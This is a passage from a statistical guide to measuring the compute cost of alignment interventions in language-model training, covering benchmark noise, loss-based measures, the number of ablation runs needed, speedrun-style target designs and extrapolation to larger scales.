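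The baseline recipe corresponds to the standard preparation, the treated recipe to the test preparation, compute to the dose and the benchmark score to the response. A treated recipe that needs twice the compute has a relative potency of one half, so M is 1 divided by the relative potency. If the two response lines are parallel, with intercepts a_baseline and a_treated and a common slope s, the horizontal distance between them is

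(a_baseline − a_treated) / s

which is the gap divided by the slope.

The order of steps in a bioassay is a useful model for developers. *1034 Analysis of Biological Assays*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, first requires the analyst to check that the two curves are similar enough in shape. If they are, the analyst then fits both sets of data together, with the curves forced to be exactly parallel, and calculates a potency. If the curves differ in shape, no single potency describes the test preparation at every dose, just as recipes with different slopes have no single compute multiple.

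Fitting both recipes together also makes better use of the runs, because the smaller treated models help to estimate the slope as well as the gap. If both recipes use the same compute levels and have the same spread, the errors in the average gap and the common slope are uncorrelated, and the simpler form of Fieller's formula applies.

The chapter notes that one assay is often not enough and analysts may need to combine several. Averaging the separate ratios of gap to slope is risky when the slopes are noisy. Suppose that two small experiments on the same pair of recipes both give a gap of 1 point, but the slope is 1 in the first and 5 in the second (invented numbers). The values of log10 M are then 1.0 and 0.2, and averaging them gives M = 4. Dividing the average gap by the average slope instead gives log10 M = 1/3, or M = 2.15. The first result is larger only because the experiment with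 the shallow slope dominates the average.

*On combining estimates of relative potency in bioassay* describes a method by the statistician David Finney that avoids this. The method adds the weighted numerators and the weighted slopes separately, divides only once, and takes the limits from Fieller's theorem. *Point and interval estimation in the combination of bioassay results* examines another method, whose limits occasionally enclose several separate ranges of potency.

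## Choosing a measure that resolves small taxes

The width of the interval on a compute multiple depends on how much a measure varies by chance and how fast it changes with compute. Switching to a better measure is often cheaper than training more models, because the developer can rescore the models it already has.

### Noise in decades

Noise in decades is the standard error of the gap divided by the slope s, where a decade is a factor of ten in compute. Since the compute multiple M satisfies log10 M = gap/s, this noise is the standard error of log10 M when the slope is known. The 95% interval for M then extends by a factor of 10^(1.96 × noise in decades) in either direction. This factor is also the smallest multiple that the measure can distinguish from 1.

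| Noise in decades | Smallest detectable M |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 91 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one benchmark measures the gap with a standard error of 0.3 points and has a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, while another has a standard error of 1.2 points and a slope of 12. The second benchmark is four times as noisy in points, but dividing by the slope gives a standard error of 0.1 decades (factors of ten) of compute, compared with 0.3 for the first. The smallest compute multiple the second can detect is 1.6, compared with 3.9 for the first. The first benchmark would need nine times as much data to match the second, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

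The units cancel in the division, so a developer can compare an accuracy in points with a loss or a probability. A measure with little noise in decades also gives a better estimate of the slope. On a straight ladder of five runs from C/100 to C, the relative error of the slope is about 0.63 times the run-to-run spread in decades.

Measuring noise in decades also shows which scores on a benchmark are most informative. The next table uses the invented four-option benchmark from the section on curve fitting, with k = 1.5, and assumes 1,000 questions. It includes only question-sampling error and treats the two models' results as independent.

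| Baseline score | Standard error of the gap (points) | Slope (points per tenfold compute) | Noise in decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.05 | 7.0 | 0.29 |
| 68% | 2.09 | 27.5 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.44 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

At 99%, the score is least noisy in points but also least useful for estimating M. The ratio is smallest at a score of (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4, where c is the score from guessing. This is 68% with four answer options and 50% if guessing scores zero. A benchmark that suits a small ablation run may therefore be a poor choice for a much larger model.

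### From accuracy to bits per byte

Where small models score close to zero, as on programming and mathematics problems, accuracy gives no credit to a model that has become much more likely to produce the right answer but still usually gets it wrong. Bits per byte does. The developer takes the probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answer and calculates

bits per byte = −log2(probability) / length of the answer in bytes

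If a model gives a 16-byte answer a probability of 1/256, the result is 8/16, or 0.5. Lower values are better.

Heineman and colleagues compared the two measures on 30 benchmarks using models with 1 billion parameters. For each measure, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio and a decision accuracy, which is how often small models rank two training datasets in the same order as larger ones. The decision accuracies below compare rankings from models with 150 million parameters to rankings from models with 1 billion.

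| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 69% | 66% |
| DROP | 11.5 | 9.9 | 57% | 59% |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. It helped most where accuracy was near zero, as on GSM8K, where ranking datasets by accuracy was no better than chance. The signal-to-noise ratio fell on DROP, on WinoGrande (a test of resolving pronouns) and on Big Bench Hard. On CommonsenseQA the ratio rose almost eightfold, but decision accuracy fell slightly.

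However, the test of decision accuracy compares each measure with itself. For bits per byte, it measures whether small models' scores predict the order of large models' scores, not whether they predict which large model will answer more questions correctly. The results therefore show that bits per byte is more stable, but not that it measures the same ability as accuracy.

### Why signal is not slope

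Heineman and colleagues define signal as the largest score difference between any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's average score. For the ratios above, the group was 25 models trained on different datasets. For noise, they use checkpoint noise, also divided by the average score.

Signal measures how much scores differ between training datasets at a fixed amount of compute, whereas the slope measures how much one recipe's scores change with more compute. A programming benchmark could have a large signal because only some of the datasets contain code, even if its scores rise slowly with compute. The signal-to-noise ratio predicts decision accuracy fairly well across benchmarks, with an R² of about 0.6, but a developer cannot convert it into a compute multiple.

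The ratios can still suggest how much a change of measure might help. If the best and worst datasets differ by the same factor in compute on both measures, the noise in decades of compute falls by the same factor as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. On MMLU that factor would be 3.7. The calculation is unreliable for GSM8K and MBPP because their accuracy ratios are too low. Among 25 models that differed only by chance, the largest difference between any two would average 3.9 standard deviations, so ratios of 1.2 and 2.0 are no evidence that accuracy separated the datasets. Even the ratio of 7.0 for bits per byte on GSM8K is less than twice the average expected from chance.

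Madaan and colleagues use a different ratio, the average score divided by the spread across their ten training runs. By this ratio, MMLU accuracy (52) looks slightly better than ARC Challenge accuracy (46), although their models still scored at chance level on MMLU and barely improved during training. The ratio can be high even when the slope is zero, as it is for a score that stays at 25%.

The same problem affects the comparison of accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. That probability stays close to the guessing level, so most of its average does not reflect learning. Subtracting the guessing level before dividing by the spread roughly shows how much the models learned relative to the noise.

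| Benchmark | Average ÷ spread, accuracy | Average ÷ spread, probability | Gain over guessing ÷ spread, accuracy | Gain over guessing ÷ spread, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU-Cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |

The probability measure's large advantage disappears on ARC Challenge, where ten runs are too few to distinguish 17 from 26 with confidence, and accuracy does better on the other two benchmarks. Because a continuous measure is not always better than accuracy, the developer should calculate the slope for both from the same ladder.

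The ranking of benchmarks also changes with model size. Heineman and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio of HellaSwag fell from 40 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 8 for models with 32 billion. For a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion. The developer should therefore measure noise in decades at the size of the ablation runs.

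### Changing the questions and averaging checkpoints

Sometimes a different question format is enough, such as the cloze version of MMLU, which has no lettered options. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means they never fell. Their 7-billion-parameter models reached 0.95 on the cloze version and only 0.09 on the standard one. A 13-billion-parameter model suddenly began to do well on the standard version after about 800 billion tokens. Scores on the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models, so the cloze version is a reasonable substitute in small ablation runs.

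A developer can also drop the questions that contribute mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the top 16 gave a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On AutoBencher, their set of questions written by a language model, using only the top six topics raised decision accuracy by 5 points. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labeling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because two such groups would share about seven subjects on average by chance, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

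Madaan and colleagues removed up to 20% of a benchmark's questions, starting with those on which models' results were least related to their overall scores, and concluded that such methods do little to reduce variance.

Keeping only 16 of the 57 subjects would almost double the question-sampling error for the same ability if the subjects were equally large. The intervention might also do its damage in a subject that the developer dropped. Selecting subjects after seeing the treated model's scores can create or hide a tax, so the developer should select them using only baseline runs and fix the list before scoring the treated model.

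Averaging a run's last few checkpoints leaves the benchmark questions unchanged. Heineman and colleagues raised decision accuracy on their 30-task average by 2.4 points this way, an unusually large gain. Among individual benchmarks measured in bits per byte, HellaSwag rose the most, from 92.4% to 94.0%. They report an improvement on all but two tasks, but five of the tasks they list did slightly worse when they averaged checkpoints for both the small and the large models.

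Averaging checkpoints also helped with curve fitting on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K, it reduced the error in the predicted accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model from 7.5 to 3.9 points, but on HumanEval the error rose from 7.7 to 8.9 points. If the developer averages checkpoints, it should average the same number from the same stage of training for both recipes and for the ladder.

### A 5% penalty measured in loss

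Shilov and colleagues measured a 5% penalty on general knowledge (6% in their introduction) for selective gradient masking, their method of confining hazardous knowledge to removable parameters. A developer might try to use loss to measure a tax this small.

If loss is proportional to C^(−γ), the relative rise in loss for a given multiple is M^γ − 1. With an illustrative exponent of γ = 0.1, a 5% penalty corresponds to

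(1/0.95)^0.1 − 1 = 0.5%

A baseline loss of 3.000 would rise to about 3.015, and a 6% penalty would raise it to 3.019. The difference between the two published figures is about 0.1% of the loss. The 38% penalty on subjects close to biology is much easier to measure because it would raise the loss by almost 5%.

Shilov and colleagues averaged their reported losses over three runs, but they quote the 5% without an interval. With three runs of each recipe and an exponent of 0.1, a 5% penalty could be distinguished from zero only if the run-to-run spread were below about 0.3% of the loss. This calculation leaves out error in the fitted curve and in the sample of test articles. The test set had 5,000 articles in each subject area, so the sampling error should be small if the developer compares the two models article by article.

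Ten runs by Madaan and colleagues give some idea of how much loss varies between seeds. The loss on the correct answers had a spread of 0.8% of its average on HumanEval and 6.6% on GSM8K. With one run of each recipe and the same exponent, those spreads correspond to 0.05 and 0.40 decades, so the smallest detectable multiples would be about 1.26 and 6. Neither benchmark could reveal a 5% penalty. However, both contain far less text than 5,000 encyclopedia articles, and the spread on general text may be much smaller, so the developer needs to measure the spread on the text it will use.

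On HumanEval, loss is still much better than accuracy. Accuracy had a final spread of 1.75 points, so to match an uncertainty of 0.05 decades of compute, it would have to rise by about 49 points per tenfold increase in compute. These models scored only 12%. On GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy would only need to rise by 1.8 points per tenfold increase to match the loss. The loss on GSM8K answers also improved less steadily during training than accuracy did.

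The 5% estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Shilov and colleagues fitted a power law without an irreducible loss to four model sizes spanning about a 56-fold range of compute. If the true curve flattens towards the top of that range, the fitted slope there is too steep and the real penalty is larger than 5%.

### How far down the curve a reading can go

Loss can also measure very large reductions in capability. Rathi and Radford used token-level filtering to make their models worse at medicine, and found a 7,000-fold slowdown in the largest one. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

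The 7,000-fold figure could be estimated from loss but not from accuracy. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In that range, accuracy barely changes with compute, but loss still did. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.1, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 2.4 times as high.

Such a low reading may lie outside the baseline ladder, though. The models of Rathi and Radford ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In compute-optimal training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so their compute spans a factor of about 870. A baseline with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would have about an eighth of the smallest model's compute. The 99% penalty on biology that Shilov and colleagues report has the same problem, since it implies a compute multiple of 100 and their ladder spans a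 factor of 56. Both figures are good evidence of a very large effect, but the exact multiples depend on extending the curve beyond the ladder.

### When loss changes but ability does not

Loss measures how well a model predicts particular text, and alignment training can change that without changing what the model can do. A model that has learned to answer in short, polite paragraphs may assign a lower probability to the wording of a reference answer even if it knows the answer just as well. It may also become overconfident. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). If training raises its confidence to 95% without changing its answers, its accuracy stays at 80% but its loss rises to 0.64. On a power law with an exponent of 0.1, that increase looks like a 12-fold tax.

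Conversely, an average over all tokens can hide serious damage to a few. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test text are the results of calculations, and an intervention raises the loss on them from 3.0 to 3.6. If the average loss was 2.0, it rises by only 0.3%, which looks like a 3% tax even though the model has become much worse at arithmetic. Similarly, an intervention that makes a model refuse harmless questions could lower the score on the answers it generates while barely changing its loss on correct answers.

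Shilov and colleagues took precautions against both problems. After deleting the parameters that held biology knowledge, they trained a single adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, so that a few badly scaled probabilities would not inflate the loss. They also plotted the losses of individual biology tokens and found that the increase was spread across many tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme values. They still caution that loss may not reflect performance on tasks.

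One of Rathi and Radford's methods removes medical tokens from the training objective, so medical loss partly measures the intervention itself. They therefore trained their largest models further to answer questions and tested them on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Medical performance fell sharply, while scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not drop noticeably.

Loss is a reasonable proxy for ability when the intervention happens during pretraining, leaves the training data almost unchanged, and does not directly target the test text. The developer should measure loss before any chat training, on varied text unrelated to the alignment material. Loss is a poor proxy when only the treated model has had training that changes its writing style or refusal behavior.

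To check whether loss reflects the tax accurately, the developer plots accuracy against loss for the models in the baseline ladder and sees whether the treated model falls on the same curve. If it scores lower than a baseline model with the same loss, loss understates the tax. If it scores higher, the extra loss may come from style or calibration. The developer can then fit one temperature to each model's probabilities on separate text and compare the losses again to see how much of the difference comes from calibration. In the overconfidence example, a temperature of 2.1 would bring the loss back to 0.50.

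Noise in accuracy limits this check, so for a small tax it can detect only a large discrepancy. If the noise is 0.1 decades, the true multiple could still be about 1.6 even when accuracy agrees with a loss-based multiple of 1.05. The developer can train an extra small model with a much stronger version of the intervention, such as ten times as many alignment documents, so that both measures show a clear effect. If they then give similar multiples, the loss-based estimate for the normal version is more credible, provided that the stronger version does the same kind of damage. If they disagree, the developer should use accuracy and accept the wider interval.

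## How many ablation runs are needed

The developer should choose the number of runs before training any, based on the smallest effect that would change the decision. Suppose the developer would drop or redesign the intervention if it required at least 10% extra compute (M = 1.10). The experiment then has to detect a gap of s × log10 M, which is 0.41 points at a slope of s = 10 and 0.12 points at s = 3.

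### From the gap to the number of runs

Let n now be the number of runs of each recipe, and let σ be the standard deviation of a recipe's score across runs, assumed equal for both. Each recipe's mean score has standard error σ/√n, so the gap between the two means has standard error σ√(2/n).

Experimenters commonly ask for 80% power at the 5% level. At the 5% level, the developer concludes that the recipes differ if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance in 5% of experiments if there were no difference. A power of 80% means that the experiment would detect a tax of the chosen size four times out of five. For this, the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

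n = 15.7 × σ² / (s × log10 M)²

The table shows the result, rounded up, for two invented slopes and two spreads. The spreads are close to those Madaan and colleagues measured in finished models on MMLU (0.5 points) and HellaSwag (0.12 points).

| Smallest M to detect | Slope 10, spread 0.5 | Slope 10, spread 0.12 | Slope 3, spread 0.5 | Slope 3, spread 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 88 | 6 | 972 | 56 |
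| 1.10 | 23 | 2 | 255 | 15 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 1 | 47 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

These counts are per recipe, so comparing two recipes takes twice as many runs. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 GPU-hours for each of their models. At that rate, 23 runs per recipe would take 920,000 GPU-hours in total.

The choice of measure affects the number of runs needed only through the ratio of spread to slope. The number grows with the square of that ratio, so a measure with half the ratio needs a quarter of the runs. On HumanEval, Madaan and colleagues found a final spread of 1.75 points in accuracy and 0.8% in loss. Detecting a 10% compute tax would take about 280 runs per recipe with accuracy, even at a generous slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. It would take only about a dozen with loss, if loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.1.

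The formula underestimates the runs needed when n is small, because its threshold of 1.96 assumes the developer already knows the spread. If the developer has to estimate the spread from the same runs, two runs per recipe leave two degrees of freedom, and the threshold rises to 4.30. For a 10% tax at a slope of 10 and a spread of 0.12, power is then about 47% with two runs per recipe and 88% with three. Adding one run per recipe makes up the shortfall for nearly every entry in the table.

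An experiment with too few runs usually fails to detect the tax, and overestimates it when it does detect it. For example, with one run of each recipe, a known spread of 0.5, a slope of 10 and a true tax of 10%, only about 9% of experiments would give a significant result. The measured gap would have to be at least 1.39 points to be significant, so a significant loss would make the 10% tax look like 38% or more. About one in 16 significant results would show a gain instead of a loss.

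### The limit set by the questions

More training runs do not reduce the error that comes from having a finite set of questions. Let q be the part of this error that would remain in the gap after unlimited runs of both recipes. The squared standard error of the gap is then 2σ²/n + q², and the number of runs becomes

n = 2σ² / ((gap/2.8)² − q²)

To estimate q, the developer takes the paired standard error and removes the flips between runs, which σ already covers:

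q² = (paired SE)² − δ/N

Here N is the number of questions and δ is the share of questions on which two runs of the same recipe disagree. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 questions, the paired error was 1.0 point and δ was 8%, so δ/N is 0.8 in squared points. Subtracting that from the squared paired error of 1.0 leaves 0.2, so q is about 0.45 points.

Suppose q is 0.4 points and σ is 0.5 points. For a 10% tax at a slope of 10, gap/2.8 is 0.15, which is less than q, so the denominator is negative and no number of runs is enough. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest gap the experiment could detect with 80% power is 2.8 × 0.4 = 1.12 points, which corresponds to M = 1.29 at a slope of 10 and M = 2.4 at a slope of 3. A 50% tax at a slope of 10 gives a gap of 1.76 points, and detecting it needs three runs per recipe, compared with two if q were zero.

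To detect the 10% tax, the developer needs more questions or a different measure. Because q is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, 7.3 times as many questions would only bring the denominator to zero, and no finite number of runs would be enough. With 15 times as many, 45 runs per recipe would be enough. If the claim is only about this exact benchmark, q drops out of the formula and the requirement is again 23 runs per recipe.

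Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two finished models. With K answers per question from each model, 80% power at the 5% level and the gap written as a fraction, it is

N = 7.85 × (data variance + prediction variance / K) / gap²

In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions, assuming a data variance of 1/9 and no prediction noise. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, the data variance should be 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. Both results support Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

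Detecting much smaller gaps takes many more problems. The two hypothetical programming models in the section on test questions had a paired data variance of 0.019. Detecting a 0.41-point gap between them would require about 8,700 problems, even with unlimited answers to each. The formula leaves out variation between training runs, so it gives only a minimum for claims about training recipes.

Sampling more answers takes much less compute than training more models, but it helps only up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

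### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer has a compute budget equal to 20 runs at compute C. A baseline ladder of four smaller runs, from C/3 down to C/100, uses about half the compute of one full run. Nine full runs of each recipe take up 18 more, leaving enough for a few smaller treated runs to check whether the two curves look parallel. With a spread of 0.5 points, and ignoring error from the questions, this design can detect a gap of about 0.66 points, which corresponds to M = 1.16 at a slope of 10 and M = 1.66 at a slope of 3.

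Most of the budget goes to repeats at one size because a small tax can be estimated well enough even with a poor estimate of the slope. An error in the slope has the same effect as an error log10 M times as large in the gap. If the slope has a standard error of 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, the equivalent error in the gap is 0.04 points at M = 1.10, far below the 0.15 points that the experiment can tolerate. At M = 10 it is a full point. A developer who expects a large tax should therefore devote more of the budget to the ladder and less to repeats. Choshen and colleagues recommend more model sizes over more seeds, but they wanted to predict a curve rather than measure a small distance between two curves.

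Smaller models allow more repeats, but they are not always cheaper for the same precision. The compute that an experiment needs is proportional to

C × (spread / slope)²

For example, suppose a run at C has a spread of 0.5 and a slope of 10, and a run at C/10 has a spread of 0.6 and a slope of 4 (invented numbers). The smaller run is three times as noisy in decades of compute, so the developer would need nine times as many runs for the same precision, each using a tenth of the compute. This would save only 10% of the compute, and the result would come from a model further from full size.

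The two recipes should get equal numbers of runs if their spreads are equal. If one recipe is more variable, the runs should be divided in proportion to the spreads, although the benefit is small. With 12 runs and spreads of 0.5 for the baseline and 1.0 for the treated recipe, six runs of each give a standard error of 0.46 points, while four baseline runs and eight treated runs give 0.43.

A developer who tests several interventions against the same baseline should train more runs of the baseline than of each intervention, because every comparison uses the baseline. The best ratio is the square root of the number of interventions, so with four interventions the baseline should have twice as many runs as each intervention. The four estimates also share any error in the baseline, so if the baseline runs happen to score too high, all four interventions will look worse than they are.

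### Reusing seeds

The developer can give a baseline run and a treated run the same random seed, so both start from the same parameter values and process shared data in the same order. If their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the 23 runs per recipe needed for a 10% tax become 12 pairs, or 14 after the small-sample correction.

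The correlation is likely to be high if the recipes are identical for most of training. When an intervention affects only the last part, the developer can train one baseline model up to that point and then continue it with and without the intervention, which also saves compute. But all the pairs that start from the same partly trained model share its peculiarities, so the developer needs several starting points to learn about the recipe in general.

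An intervention that changes the data from the first step may leave almost no correlation between runs that share a seed, since small early differences grow during training. A change in the model's architecture can have the same effect, because the same seed may no longer produce the same starting values. If ρ is near zero, using the same seeds does no harm, but analyzing the results as pairs makes a real difference harder to detect. With three runs of each recipe, the gap must exceed 4.30 standard errors to be significant in a paired analysis, compared with 2.78 in an unpaired one. The developer should choose the analysis before looking at the gap.

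Seeds and data order should both differ from one pair to the next. A developer who keeps the data order fixed, as Madaan and colleagues did, will probably measure a smaller spread, but the result will apply only to that order.

### Pilot runs

The formulas use the slope, σ, δ and q, and published values of these may not apply to the developer's models. The developer can estimate them from a pilot, which is a small set of preliminary runs. The baseline ladder gives the slope, a few repeats of the baseline give σ and δ, and one treated run gives a first estimate of q.

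Since n depends on σ², an error in the estimated spread has a large effect on the number of runs planned. If five pilot runs give an estimated spread of 0.5 points, the calculation gives 23 runs per recipe for a 10% tax at a slope of 10. A cautious developer would instead plan with an upper limit that has an 80% chance of exceeding the true spread. With five pilot runs, this limit is 1.56 times the estimated spread, which raises n to 56. With ten pilot runs and the same estimated spread, the factor is 1.29 and n is 39.

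A pilot with shorter training runs uses less compute, but the spread in scores may be larger at the end of training. Madaan and colleagues measured the average spread on HumanEval over the course of training. A plan based on that average would include only 40% of the runs needed for finished models.

Results on individual questions can make a pilot's estimate of noise more precise. Wang simulated five repeats of a test with 100 questions and estimated the noise both from the five total scores and from the variation in the answers to each question. The estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate. The per-question method works only if the questions vary independently, as they do when a finished model samples its answers again. A new training seed can shift many answers together, and the method would not capture that shift.

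Wang found that the shift in scores from changing the training seed depends on the benchmark. Pairs of models that differed only in their seed had significantly different scores more often than expected by chance on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and less often than expected on HellaSwag. The developer can run the same check on its own pilot models. If runs of one recipe often differ significantly, the developer needs total scores from repeated runs.

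A pilot can also reveal occasional failures. If a third of runs scored 8 points low, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspected for their Greek models, the spread would be 3.8 points, and detecting a 10% tax at a slope of 10 would take about 1,300 runs per recipe. It would be better to find the cause of the failures before adding runs.

The pilot runs can count towards the main study if the recipes do not change and the developer sets n from the spread alone. Checking the gap and adding runs until it becomes significant produces more false alarms. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 14%.

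### Training to a target

All these designs compare scores at equal compute. A developer can instead train the treated recipe until it matches the baseline's score. The multiple is then the compute the treated run used divided by the baseline's compute, and the developer does not need to convert benchmark points into compute.

The best-known example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

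The contest has an explicit rule about chance. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) requires contestants to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the recipe's mean loss is no higher than 3.28. One lucky run is therefore not enough. If the true mean is m below the target, the number of runs for 80% power is about

n = 10 × σ² / m²

With a hypothetical spread of 0.0015, a contestant would need 6 runs if the mean is 3.278 and 23 if it is 3.279, before any correction for small samples. A contestant can pass with fewer runs by training slightly longer than necessary, but this makes the recipe look a little slower than it is.

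The rule exempts changes that only make the software run faster, since these should not affect the loss. Four consecutive records used the exemption, and later tests showed that at least two of them, and probably all four, had a mean loss of 3.281, which is 0.001 too high. Jordan and colleagues think a change in numerical settings during an earlier re-timing caused this, not the records themselves, and let the records stand. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.1, the excess is equivalent to about 0.3% of compute. One of these records had beaten its predecessor by only 0.4%. A developer who expects an intervention to have no effect on capability should test that assumption too.

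With enough runs, even a trivially small improvement can pass a significance test. The rules in *record submissions*, for a similar contest, also require the loss to improve by at least 0.005 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This is the same idea as choosing, before the experiment, the smallest tax that matters.

One track of the speedrun fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of minutes, so ratios between its results are close to compute ratios. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 3,290 steps for the baseline and 2,600 for the best human record. The baseline takes 1.27 times as many steps as the record (3,290/2,600), which is its multiple. An alignment intervention that raised the step count from 2,600 to 3,290 would have a tax of the same size.

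Loss varies so little between runs that contestants can detect much smaller differences. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a change to the model's attention layers that allowed 30 fewer training steps and lowered the record by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%, to 81.2 seconds. With the invented spread of 0.0015 and an exponent of 0.1, seven runs of each recipe would be enough to detect a gain of that size.

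### What the target design leaves uncertain

Results are still noisy when models are trained to a target score. A chance error in a score changes the compute at which the model appears to reach the target, and the size of this change is again the error divided by the slope. With a spread of 0.5 points and a slope of 10, detecting a 10% tax still takes about 23 runs per recipe. Unlike the speedrun's fixed target, a developer's target is the baseline's average score, which has its own error.

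The developer also can't train one model until it reaches the target, because the length of a run is set in advance and the learning rate has to fall towards the end. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for faster recipes in about 10,000 runs. One agent sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had fallen. To measure an alignment tax, it is safer to train treated models for several planned lengths, such as C, 1.1C, 1.25C and 1.5C, let each run finish, and interpolate to the length at which the average score equals the baseline's.

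Stopping at the first checkpoint that reaches the target would underestimate the compute multiple, because an upward fluctuation is enough to end the run. If ten checkpoints have the same true score and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest will be about 0.6 points too high on average. At a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, this would lower the estimated multiple by 13%.

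The design takes a lot of compute when the tax is large. A multiple of 10 requires a treated run with ten times the baseline's compute, and no run is large enough if the treated recipe levels off below the target. The design is therefore best suited to small taxes and to measures with little noise, such as loss.

Time is a poor substitute for compute in this kind of comparison. When the speedrun's organizers re-timed the 21st record under new timing rules, the same recipe took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933, an increase of 2.2%. Over the whole contest, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes only a factor of about 1.1 to savings other than fewer arithmetic operations. That is a small part of the 30-fold speedup, but it is twice as large as a 5% tax, so the developer should count operations.

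Unequal tuning can also distort the ratio. Prime Intellect found that the agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and abandoned ideas that might have worked. For one recipe, removing unhelpful components and readjusting the settings saved about 20 steps out of nearly 3,000. A treated recipe that runs with the baseline's settings could appear to need more compute by a similar proportion because it wasn't tuned separately.

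Selection works in the opposite direction. METR points out that the list of records shows only the ideas that succeeded. If contestants tested 100 useless changes at the 1% level, one would pass on average. A developer who tries several versions of an intervention and keeps the one with the smallest tax has the same problem, and should retrain that version with new seeds before estimating its multiple.

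## Carrying a small-scale estimate to the full-size model

Repeated ablation runs measure the compute multiple at the scale of those runs, but the developer has to decide about a full-size run that may use thousands of times as much compute. If the true multiple changes with scale, the small runs can give a narrow interval around a number that is wrong for the full-size model.

### What repeats cannot reduce

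Let ν be the noise in decades with one run of each recipe, and let n be the number of runs of each. Let ω be the standard deviation of the change in the true log10 M between the ablation scale and full scale. If the developer uses the small-scale estimate for the full-size model, then, leaving out question-sampling error,

variance of log10 M = ν²/n + ω²

More runs shrink only the first term. The table uses a spread of 0.5 points and a slope of 10, which give ν = 0.071. It also uses an invented ω of 0.05, which means that the true multiple typically changes by a factor of about 1.12. Each entry is the factor by which the 95% interval extends in either direction.

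| Runs of each recipe | Interval factor at the ablation scale | Interval factor at full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| 23 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.25 |

Going from 4 runs to 23 takes almost six times as much compute and barely narrows the full-scale interval. The repeats also provide no information about ω, because they all use the same amount of compute. The developer can learn about ω only from runs at other scales, or from what happened when other people scaled up similar changes.

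### Rankings carry over better than multiples

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of how well small runs predict the results of larger ones. It compares training data, using models trained on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Rankings from the 150-million-parameter models matched those from the largest models for about 80% of pairs of collections. About 60 of the 300 possible pairs were therefore in the wrong order, compared with an expected 150 from guessing.

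Some of those 60 may be errors in the large-scale ranking. For some collections, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most tasks. The gap between two such collections on one benchmark would have a standard error of 1.6 points even with three runs of each. Other cases among the 60 are probably real reversals. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the scaling trends of different collections cross, although they found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise.

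How well small runs predict rankings also depends on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy were predictable with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target runs. On BoolQ, only unfinished checkpoints of the target runs predicted rankings better than chance.

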